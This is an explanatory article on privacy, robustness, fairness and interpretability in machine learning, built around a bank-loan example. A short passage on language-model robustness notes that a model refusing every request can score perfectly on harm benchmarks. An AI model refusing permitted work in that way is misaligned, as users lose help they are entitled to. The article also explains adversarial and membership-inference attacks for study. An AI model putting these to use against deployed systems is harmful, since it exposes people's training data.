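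Factual accuracy also falls. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia-style articles and used a program to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the program found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma (39.1%), even though the real articles were written after OpenAI trained it. The program can make mistakes, but in a related test human raters also found more unsupported claims from a privately trained model.

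Private training can prevent a model from learning even facts that appear often in its data. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model didn't learn even those. The experiment used only 30 facts, so the threshold could be quite different in a large training run. A model that hasn't learned a fact may state a false one instead of giving no answer, and the private models spread their predictions over more candidate words.

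Many developers prefer to start with an ordinary model and use private training only for *fine-tuning*, the further training on their own data. The amount of accuracy lost varies a lot. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At ε = 3, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% for Gemma-2-2B, but from 80% to 46% for the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 recovered only about two percentage points for LLaMA and less than one for Gemma. The loss of accuracy can also be greater for some groups of people than for others.

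Some of this protection may be unnecessary for a particular service. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD defends against someone who has the model's parameters, whereas users of many deployed models see only the generated text.

### What the guarantee leaves out

**Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from other people's data.** If a bank's records show that people with two missed payments usually default, the bank will conclude that a new applicant with two missed payments is a bad risk. It would conclude the same if she had never been a customer. Near and Darais say that the guarantee doesn't cover such inferences. Preventing them would make a loan model useless, because its purpose is to draw conclusions about new applicants.

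**Information spread over many records gets less protection.** The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but in practice the developer chooses a *unit of privacy*, which may be smaller than a person. If the bank's unit is a single payment, the guarantee hides whether a customer missed her payment in March, but it may not hide that she missed payments all year. Using all of a customer's records as the unit would be safer, but it would require more noise.

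VaultGemma's unit is a passage of 1,024 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one passage, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A person's address, for example, might well appear on several websites. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies together, the general limit on the change in probability rises from e², about 7, to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and δ also grows.

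**The guarantee also doesn't cover whether anyone should be using the data for this purpose.** The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Patients tell a doctor about their drinking to get treatment. If the hospital trains a model on their files and sells it to the bank for setting interest rates, the flow breaks those norms, however small ε is. Dwork makes much the same distinction in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. People usually use "loss of privacy" to mean that someone has lost control over who gets information, where it goes or what it is for. Differential privacy addresses the problem of publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members, which remains even after those other problems have been solved.

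### How a stated guarantee can mislead

A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy and still protect people poorly. NIST published its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025, partly to help buyers judge vendors' promises. The 2023 draft warns of "privacy theater" and shows how a low ε can mislead.

The value of ε means little without δ. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be stated as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first looks stronger because its ε is smaller, but both describe the same procedure. Values of ε are also not comparable when one guarantee protects a customer and the other protects a single payment.

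A guarantee for one release also doesn't cover any others. If the bank retrains its model every month on the same customers at ε = 1, simple addition gives a bound of ε = 12 for the year. If it also publishes exact figures from the same records, those figures have no protection. Data added later isn't covered either. According to *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its original training data. If the bank fine-tuned it on applicants' letters without differential privacy, the letters would have no such protection.

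Software mistakes can also undermine the guarantee. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round, so a little noise added to a very large number can vanish. If outsiders can submit their own queries, the time a query takes may reveal whether someone is in the data. Near and Darais advise using well-tested libraries for this reason. But even *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which presents the library Google used for VaultGemma, warns that private training is hard to implement correctly and to audit when it is fitted into existing software.

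### Why the finished model can't confirm it

Privacy has the most widely accepted formal definition of the criteria discussed here. Ferry and colleagues call differential privacy the leading approach, and Near and Darais show that its common variants can all be converted into a statement about ε and δ. Fairness definitions are harder to reconcile, since the same loan model can satisfy demographic parity but violate equalized odds, or the reverse.

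But the definition applies to the training procedure, so an auditor can't confirm that it holds by inspecting the finished model, just as someone who finds a survey form marked "yes" can't tell whether the customer flipped any coins. The auditor needs to see the code, the settings and how the developer divided the data into units.

An attack on a model can provide evidence against a privacy guarantee, but a failed attack doesn't establish one. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text, but their memorisation rates had been falling with each version because of other changes in design and training. A future model could therefore pass the same test without any privacy guarantee.

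## How is robustness defined, and against what changes?

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record, whereas robustness concerns changes in the inputs the model receives after training. NIST takes its definition from an international standard, which counts a system as robust if it maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify the circumstances or how to measure performance, so someone must choose both before testing a model. NIST also wants systems to cope with unanticipated uses, which testers can't specify in advance.

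### Small changes and shifts

Sometimes a single input changes slightly, by accident or because someone wants to fool the model. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to withstand the worst such change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial, call a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the largest change allowed. To score a whole model, one can take the worst-case loss for each input and average it:

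average over (x, y) of max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

The true answer is y, δ is the change to the input, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong prediction.

*Distributional robustness* concerns a shift in the population or setting. Binkyte and colleagues define it as a loss that stays within a bound across a family of distributions, so the number to keep low is

max<sub>e ∈ E</sub> (average over (x, y) from D<sub>e</sub> of ℓ(f(x), y))

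Each e is a setting and D<sub>e</sub> is the population of cases in that setting. The shift may be in the population, in the measurements, or in the process that produces the outcomes. For the bank, these could be a new branch in a town with younger customers, a credit bureau that starts counting late payments differently, and a recession. If the model is wrong about 8% of applicants in ordinary years and 25% in a recession, its worst-case error over those two settings is 25%, however rare recessions are.

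In the formula for small changes, the maximum is inside the average, so each applicant gets her own worst change, and the true answer stays the same. In the formula for shifts, the maximum is outside the average, so one shift affects everybody, and the true answers can change too. For example, an applicant who would have repaid a year earlier can default in a recession, even with an identical application. A model that withstands every small change may therefore still fail in a recession.

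### A readable model that is easy to tip

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a linear model:

score = 2 × income − debt ratio + accounts

Income and the number of accounts in good standing are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the debt ratio is the share of the applicant's credit limit that she is using. The bank approves anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with an income of 0.5, a debt ratio of 0.4 and an accounts figure of 0.2 scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

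The worst change lowers her income and accounts and raises her debt ratio. If each moves by ε, the score falls by 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε, so the limit is

score / sum of the absolute weights = 0.8 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.2

If every input moves by 0.2, the inputs become 0.3, 0.6 and 0, and the score becomes zero. Moving each input slightly further flips the decision.

The limit depends on how one measures the change. For straight-line (Euclidean) distance, it is 0.8/√6, or about 0.33. If only the income figure can be wrong, it is 0.4.

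Anyone reading this model can see that income counts double and debt counts against an applicant, but they can't see how fragile a decision is without doing the division. A model with 100 inputs and weights of 1 or −1 is just as easy to describe, yet a score of 0.8 changes sign once every input moves by just over 0.008 in the direction that lowers the score. Images have thousands of inputs, which helps to explain why changes too small to see can alter how a model classifies them.

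Brau and colleagues separate robustness from *certifiability*, which is whether one can prove by computation that a prediction is robust. A linear model is easy to certify, but it isn't robust if its scores are close to zero. A neural network may be robust even though nobody can prove it. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so if the applicant above is going to default, the bank will make the same mistake about everyone within 0.2 of her.

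Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a model that approves everyone makes the same decision however an application is changed. Researchers therefore report *robust accuracy*, the share of test cases that a model gets right and would still get right after any allowed change.

### Certifying a neural network

For standard neural networks, checking exactly whether any allowed change would alter a prediction is NP-complete. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes an alternative approach that generalises the division used for the linear model. It guarantees that a yes/no prediction will stay the same under any change smaller than |score|/K, where K is a limit on how fast the score can change. For an ordinary network, the easily computed K is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful, so the paper introduces networks designed to keep K small, with up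 to two billion parameters.

*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method turns the original classifier into a new, "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random bell-curve noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
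2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose the original classifier gives the top answer with probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability p<sub>B</sub>. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the *certified radius* R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of this length could move one value by 163 or a thousand values by about 5 each.

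The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. After a short shift, the cloud still mostly overlaps its original position, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even for that classifier, a shift of 0.3 lowers the top answer's share only from 90% to about 75%, and it takes a shift of 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

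The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. It is also slightly uncertain, because the method can only estimate the probabilities from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method abstains when the vote among the noisy copies is too close.

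More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a smoothed classifier got right with a certificate for at least the given radius:

| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
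|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |

No row is best at every radius, so which classifier is most robust depends on the size of change that matters. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to pick the noise level for each picture. After they trained the classifier further, this version certified 45.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0.

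### Certified and measured results

Testers can also attack a model and count how many pictures it still gets right. This measured accuracy can be too high, because the attack may miss a change that would have fooled the model, while a certified accuracy can be too low. *LiST* (2026) points out that the model's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 model whose developers proved a robust accuracy of 32.24%. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

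Most models on the leaderboard have only a measured accuracy under attack. In this test, an attack may change every colour value by up to 8 out of 255. An ordinarily trained model's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0%, while the leading model's, from 2024, falls from 93.68% to 73.71%. A stronger attack can lower these figures further. One model's accuracy dropped from 71.28% under the standard attacks to 64.20% under a stronger one.

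For certified accuracy, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for Cohen and colleagues' original method. (An older method is slightly ahead at 0.5, with 63.4%.)

The 62.8% and 73.71% figures aren't comparable because the two tests allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, far beyond a radius of 0.5. But a radius of 0.5 allows a single value to move by half its range, which the leaderboard's test forbids. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a measured average of 76.4% over 20 models for changes of length up to 0.5. Some of the gap between 76.4% and 62.8% may come from changes that the attacks missed, and some from robustness that the proofs can't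 establish.

Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. The leaderboard makes this loss look small, at about one percentage point for the best robust model, because the ordinary model it lists is weak. The best ordinary models reach 99.5%. Bunzel could match 96 of the leaderboard's 98 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and these robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

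### Applicants who know the score

In credit scoring, applicants can deliberately make substantial changes to a model's inputs, for example by asking for a higher credit limit or opening more accounts. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and both suggest ways to improve them.

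In the linear model above, an applicant with an income of 0.2, a debt ratio of 0.6 and an accounts figure of 0.1 scores −0.1, so the bank refuses her. If she persuades her card company to double her limit and spends as before, her debt ratio falls to 0.3 and her score rises to 0.2. The bank now approves her, though she is no more likely to repay.

One such applicant is a small problem for the bank. But if thousands do the same, the whole population shifts, and a debt ratio of 0.3 no longer means what it did in the training data. Lipton argues that this may destroy the score's predictive power, though he doesn't measure the effect.

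Publishing a readable model makes this easier, because applicants can see from the weights which inputs to change. Readability can also help the bank, since an officer who sees "debt ratio" among the inputs may realise how easily people can alter it. But the officer would have to know about credit limits, which the weights don't show. Keeping the model secret would not prevent the problem, because applicants can learn from advice and from trial and error.

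### Who chooses the changes

Both formulas take the set of changes as given, so people have to choose it. For images, a small distance stands in for "looks the same to a person". Robustness to such small changes is a reasonable minimum, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, moving a picture one pixel to the left can change thousands of values by large amounts, even though the picture still looks the same to a person.

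The set of changes can also be too large. If a bank required its decisions to stay the same under any change of 0.2 in income, the model would have to ignore differences that affect repayment. Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness has a similar form and the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which applicants count as alike.

### Language models

For language models, there isn't even an agreed minimum standard of robustness. If an applicant writes to the bank, "I have not missed a payment," deleting the single word "not" reverses the meaning. Translating the letter into Spanish changes nearly every word but should make no difference to how the model treats it. The number of altered words is therefore a poor guide to which letters a model should treat alike.

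*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the worst-case risk over a set of admissible attacks. It treats the stability of a model's outputs under small input changes as a separate property. The formula is exact, but calculating a value requires specifying the set of attacks. Working definitions can be very broad. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes consistency, correctness and stability in unexpected situations, as well as hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods.

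Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made robustness harder to define and evaluate. An image classifier should give the same answer for a picture and a slightly altered copy, so testers only need to try small changes to the original. A rule for language models such as "never produce harmful text" applies to every possible input, and researchers usually don't limit which inputs can be tried. Some successful attacks reveal no new weakness, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence the user supplied, but researchers have no common standard for which inputs count as valid.

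Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model. According to Rando and colleagues, these automatic judges do worse than people, and many classify any answer other than a refusal as harmful. If a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the model can get a nearly perfect score while failing in the cases that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so testers have to measure usefulness too, which has no single test either.

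*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that a language model can give many different answers to one question, so testers need to compare whole distributions of possible responses. It adds that developers train their models towards different aims, which makes it hard to know whether a benchmark measures the same property in each model. Some robustness benchmarks, for instance, include compliance with copyright.

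The bank could still write its own list of changes that shouldn't matter, such as corrected spelling, a translation or reordered paragraphs, and count how often each one reverses a decision. That would give it an exact figure for its own letters, but a competitor with a different list couldn't compare its figure with the bank's to tell which model was more robust.

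## Can a system meet one criterion and fail another?

The bank's list of harmless changes would show how its model handles a translated letter, but not whether the model is fair to group B or whether anyone can understand it. A single counterexample is enough to show that one criterion doesn't guarantee another.

### Counterexamples

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a single rule that refuses everyone from a certain postcode and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants from each group, 50 from group A and 700 from group B live in that postcode. The bank approves 95% of group A and 30% of group B, so the rule fails demographic parity. If postcode is unrelated to repayment, the same gap appears among the people who would repay, so the rule also fails equalized odds.

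The rule does well on the other criteria. It is simple enough for a child to follow. If a manager made it up without looking at any customer's data, it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, because no record could have influenced it. Errors in an applicant's income or debts can't change the decision. The bank could publish the rule, and a regulator could summon the bank to defend it.

Other loan systems separate other pairs of criteria:

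| Loan system | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A large neural network with equal true and false positive rates in both groups | Fairness (equalized odds) | Interpretability |
| A large neural network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1 | Privacy | Interpretability |
| A short list of rules, one of which fits a single past customer, down to her date of birth | Interpretability | Privacy |
| A model with published data, tests and weights, fitted in good years and used on new applicants in a recession | Transparency | Robustness |
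| A secret model that stays accurate in a recession | Robustness | Transparency |
| A scorecard that an ombudsman can inspect and challenge, but that wrongly refuses more people in group B | Accountability | Fairness |

These examples show that the criteria are separate, but not that they conflict. Two criteria conflict when improving a system by one makes it worse by the other. The bank could delete the rule about the single customer and still have a readable list. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, treat fairness and privacy as properties that a readable model may or may not have, each with its own test. They recommend comparing many equally accurate models to find one that does well by every criterion.

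### Simple rules can be unfair

Many people expect simple rules to be fairer, since they are easier to check. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplicity has a cost in fairness. In their model, a lender, college or employer ranks applicants by a score and accepts them from the top down until the places run out. They make four main assumptions:

- An applicant's true value, such as her chance of repaying, depends on her features and not on her group.
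- One group is at a disadvantage at every level. The more valuable a combination of features is, the higher the ratio of group A applicants to group B applicants who have it.
- A simple score sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as in "steady income, anything else". Dropping features from a model produces cells like this, and so does a short decision tree.
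- At least one cell mixes applicants of different value, and no averages are equal by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a score by its *efficiency*, the average value of the accepted applicants, and its *equity*, the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove that for every simple score, there is a more complicated one that does at least as well on both measures however many applicants the bank accepts, and strictly better on both for at least one number of accepted applicants. They also prove that if a score ignores group membership and gives applicants of different value the same result, adding group membership makes it more efficient but less equitable.

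A small example shows how this happens. Suppose only two features affect repayment:

| Features | Share who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no missed payments | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| Steady income only | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| No missed payments only | 50% | 200 | 300 |
| Neither | 20% | 100 | 400 |

The bank can make 280 loans. To keep things simple, it ignores missed payments and lends to people with a steady income, choosing at random among the 1,000 who have one. The next table compares the average results of this rule with three others:

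| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 224 | 56 | 252 |
| Income only | 196 | 84 | 210 |
| Income and group, highest repayment first | 280 | 0 | 216 |
| Group B's 100 best applicants first, then income only | 140 | 140 | 222 |

Simplifying the lending rule gives the bank a reason to discriminate that it didn't have before. When the bank uses both income and payment record, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict whether she will repay. It does help when the bank looks only at income. Among people with a steady income, 77% of group A would repay and 70% of group B, because more of group A have a clean payment record. A bank that cares only about repayment can therefore gain six repaid loans by serving group A first, which leaves group B with no loans.

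The rule in the last row beats the income-only rule on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. But it does so by explicitly favouring group B, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this on purpose, partly so that lawmakers can see what would be lost under such a ban. Of the two rules in the table that ignore group membership, the simpler one gives group B more loans (84 against 56). So the theorem doesn't imply that a bank would become fairer by replacing a simple rule with its most accurate model.

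The theorem is also less about readability than the title suggests. The harm comes from losing information, which a model can do without becoming easier to read. A more general version of the theorem covers any score, however complicated, that ignores group membership and gives applicants of different value the same cell average. A neural network that never sees missed payments could have the same problem as the income-only rule. Meanwhile, the four-row table of features is readable and doesn't group different applicants together.

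The assumption about disadvantage matters too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which group A has a slightly higher average value overall (0.182 against 0.174), but group B has the higher average both among people with a certain feature and among people without it. In this example, adding group membership to a simple score helps group B.

The theorem may help explain some real events. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and a leading interpretation is that employers who lost this information relied more on race.

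Agarwal (2021) applied the same framework to models with yes-or-no outputs in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and Ferry and colleagues report that the result was similar. They also describe experiments that varied the number of features a model could use. The effect on fairness depended on how closely the features, the protected attribute and the outcome were correlated, so the size of the conflict has to be measured case by case.

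### Explanations can reveal the training data

A bank that explains its decisions reveals more information about its model, some of it about past customers. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could use explanations for membership inference. They concentrated on *gradient explanations*, which score each input by how fast the prediction changes when that input changes.

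Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training examples. A small change to one of those examples then barely affects the prediction, so the scores in its explanation are all close to zero. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its scores vary by less than a threshold. Half of the test records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

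| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| US census | 24 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked on two models that had *overfitted*, meaning they did much better on their training data than on new data. It failed on the two that had barely overfitted. It also failed on pictures, where the scores vary too much from one picture to the next. A loan scorecard with five features is probably closer to the census model. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a survey, warns against assuming that gradient explanations leak information at one fixed rate.

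Explanations also gave no extra help to an attacker who could already calculate the model's error on a record. They help most when the bank reveals only a decision and an explanation, and the attacker doesn't know whether the customer repaid.

The attack detected no leak from two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad. Both run the model on many altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues suspect that these copies are so unlike real data that the model's behaviour on them is more or less arbitrary. If so, these explanations protect the training data partly because they are less informative about the model.

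An average success rate can hide serious privacy leaks, as *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) points out. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 1% of the people in the training data and labels everyone else as absent from it. If half the people tested were in the data, the attack's overall accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than guessing, but the people it identifies have lost their privacy completely.

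Explanations by example, which show the training records that most influenced a prediction, are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues asked for explanations of training records. When each explanation contained five records, 63% of the diabetic patients' records and 21% of the census records appeared in their own explanations. The models were logistic regressions, which are simple by current standards.

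Unusual people were often more exposed. All the diabetic patients under ten appeared in their own explanations, although each training set of 2,000 had only about four of them. But belonging to a minority did not always increase the risk. In the census data, 16% of Black people appeared in their own explanations, which was below the average. An attacker who chose queries carefully could recover 1,790 of the 1,800 pictures in a set of dogs and fish.

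A readable model can leak information about its training data even when no separate explanation is provided. Ferry and colleagues describe work that reconstructs a rough, probabilistic version of the training data from the structure of a decision tree.

The bank could train its model with differential privacy. Explanations computed from that model would then have the same guarantee, as long as the method doesn't go back to the original records. This condition rules out explanations by example. Ferry and colleagues report that maps of the important regions in medical and other images became less accurate in experiments as the privacy guarantee became stricter. The conflict is therefore quite general, but how much a particular explanation leaks depends on the method and on how much the model has overfitted.

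### Private training can cost small groups more

DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change the model. Fitting records from a small group often requires larger changes, because the model has learned mostly from other people's data.

Suppose a batch contains 950 customers from group A and 50 from group B. The model already fits group A fairly well, so each of those customers has a gradient of length 0.5, while each customer from group B has one of length 5. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, they add up to a length of 475 for group A and 250 for group B. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves group A's total at 475 and cuts group B's to 50. Group B's share of the combined total falls from 34% to 10%, and the noise added afterwards can more easily obscure its remaining contribution.

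Ferry and colleagues summarise a large study of image and text models by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In that study, adding a privacy guarantee reduced accuracy most for groups on which the ordinary model was already least accurate, such as people with darker skin in face recognition. Later studies found larger drops in accuracy for small groups in X-ray classification and in predicting which patients would die. The gap can appear even when the groups are only slightly unequal in size and the privacy guarantee is loose.

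The size of the gap depends on the training method. PATE, an alternative to DP-SGD, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, adding noise to the count. It also harmed small groups, but less than DP-SGD did at similar levels of privacy. Using a different clipping limit for each group can narrow the gap, but isn't guaranteed to. A more encouraging theoretical result limits how much private training can reduce fairness, and this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training records.

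Noise can sometimes benefit small groups. When researchers simulated how the US would share out school funds using noisy census figures, small districts often received too much money and large ones too little. One cause is that officials can't publish a negative number of children, so negative results are replaced with zero. This raises the average, especially for small counts.

Under strict differential privacy (the version without δ), a training procedure cannot guarantee exact fairness unless it returns only models that treat everyone the same. Suppose a bank's model approves exactly those applicants who have missed no payments. This model is unfair on some possible datasets, such as one in which everyone in group A who would repay has missed no payments and everyone in group B who would repay has missed at least one. The bank's real data can be changed into that dataset one record at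 a time, and each change reduces the probability that training returns this model by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. If the probability is above zero on the real data, it is also above zero on that dataset. A procedure that never returns an unfair model can therefore never return this one, whatever the data. The same argument applies to every model that approves some applicants and refuses others.

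This is less serious than it sounds, because with 1,000 records and ε = 1, the argument may depend on an event with a probability as low as e<sup>−2000</sup>. Ferry and colleagues describe algorithms that satisfy differential privacy and return an approximately fair model with high probability. In practice, the conflict comes from clipping and noise, and the bank has to measure it.

Fairness can also reduce privacy. A model has to rely more on each member of a small group to fit that group as well as a large one. In one set of experiments, fairness constraints made membership inference easier, especially for the disadvantaged group. Another study found that these constraints sometimes narrowed the difference in privacy risk between groups and sometimes widened it.

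### Where one criterion helps another

Training a model to be robust can also make it easier to interpret. In a linear model, the worst small change to the inputs shifts the output in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. Training against that change therefore penalises large weights, and this kind of penalty tends to reduce weak weights to exactly zero, so a loan model with 100 inputs may end up using far fewer.

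Something similar seems to happen in image models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary models with ones trained on adversarial images. Gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the result, looked like noise for the ordinary models but highlighted features that people recognise, such as edges, for the robust ones.

An explanation map that looks sensible may still be a poor guide to how the model works. Ferry and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate a model's output and its explanation together, so an explanation can look ordinary even when someone has tampered with the input. Making a model more robust can also make it less private. Shokri and colleagues cite a study by Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), which found that robust models are more vulnerable to membership inference.

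Fairness and privacy sometimes support each other and make models simpler. Ferry and colleagues report that fairness constraints can reduce overfitting and lead to sparser models. They also describe a partly random method for selecting candidates, in which higher scores give better chances. The method satisfies differential privacy and, under certain conditions, gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of selection. These benefits are narrower than the conflicts, because the selection method needs a fixed number of places and groups with particular properties, whereas private training has harmed small groups in many kinds of data.

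### Do the conflicts have a common cause?

Binkyte and colleagues think the criteria can conflict. In their scheme, each criterion requires a model to ignore certain changes, and a conflict arises when another criterion, or accuracy, requires the model to respond to one of those changes.

Differentially private training must produce nearly the same model whether or not any one of the bank's customers is in the data, but a model can't serve a group of 50 people well without being sensitive to each of them. An explanation by example changes if the bank deletes the example, and differential privacy forbids that kind of dependence on one record.

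Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal model can reduce the conflicts between criteria by showing which influences to block. In their simulated hospital data, a patient's age affects readmission in three ways. They count the effect through laboratory results as legitimate, but the direct effect and the effect through insurance type as unfair. The records also contain traces of each hospital's equipment, which help predict readmission in the hospitals a model was trained on but not in a new one.

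Adding noise to every input made predictions worse, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from other inputs. A general fairness penalty weakened the legitimate influence of age as well as the unfair influences. A model that used only the inputs permitted under the causal diagram did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did better in the new hospital.

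The simulation is weak evidence that this would work elsewhere. Binkyte and colleagues chose a single artificial example to make the conflicts clear, and they gave the winning model the correct diagram. A bank would have to draw its own diagram, and a mistake in it could lead the bank to block the wrong influences. They also accept that some disagreements are about values. People may know that age affects an outcome and still think it unfair to use age.

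The scheme defines explainability without reference to a human reader. So does the simulation, which measures it as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from causally justified inputs. The scheme therefore can't account for the conflict that Kleinberg and Mullainathan found, in which the bank drops a relevant feature because people struggle with long rules. The scheme requires an explainable model to respond to relevant changes, so by its standard the income-only rule, which ignores missed payments, is less explainable than the full model.

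Transparency, which the scheme leaves out along with accountability, can also conflict with other criteria. Publishing the loan model's training data would make the model more transparent but violate customers' privacy, even though the model's behaviour would not change.

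## Why is interpretability used in place of criteria that are hard to measure?

People who worry that a model is unfair, leaks private data or will fail in a recession often ask for interpretability, though an interpretable model can still have any of these problems. In the United States, for example, lenders may not collect demographic information in connection with a credit transaction, with some exceptions such as mortgages, as Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*. Without that information, lenders can't compute group fairness metrics. But they must tell refused applicants the reasons for the refusal, and the regulations justify this requirement as a way of preventing discrimination.

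### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability a "popular fallback" for criteria that nobody can completely quantify. Applied to the bank, their argument goes like this:

1. The bank wants a loan model that doesn't discriminate.
2. It has no complete test for discrimination, because nobody can list every hidden factor that might cause it.
3. A person can often tell a good reason for refusing a loan from a bad one.
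4. The bank should therefore make the model show its reasons and have a person judge them.

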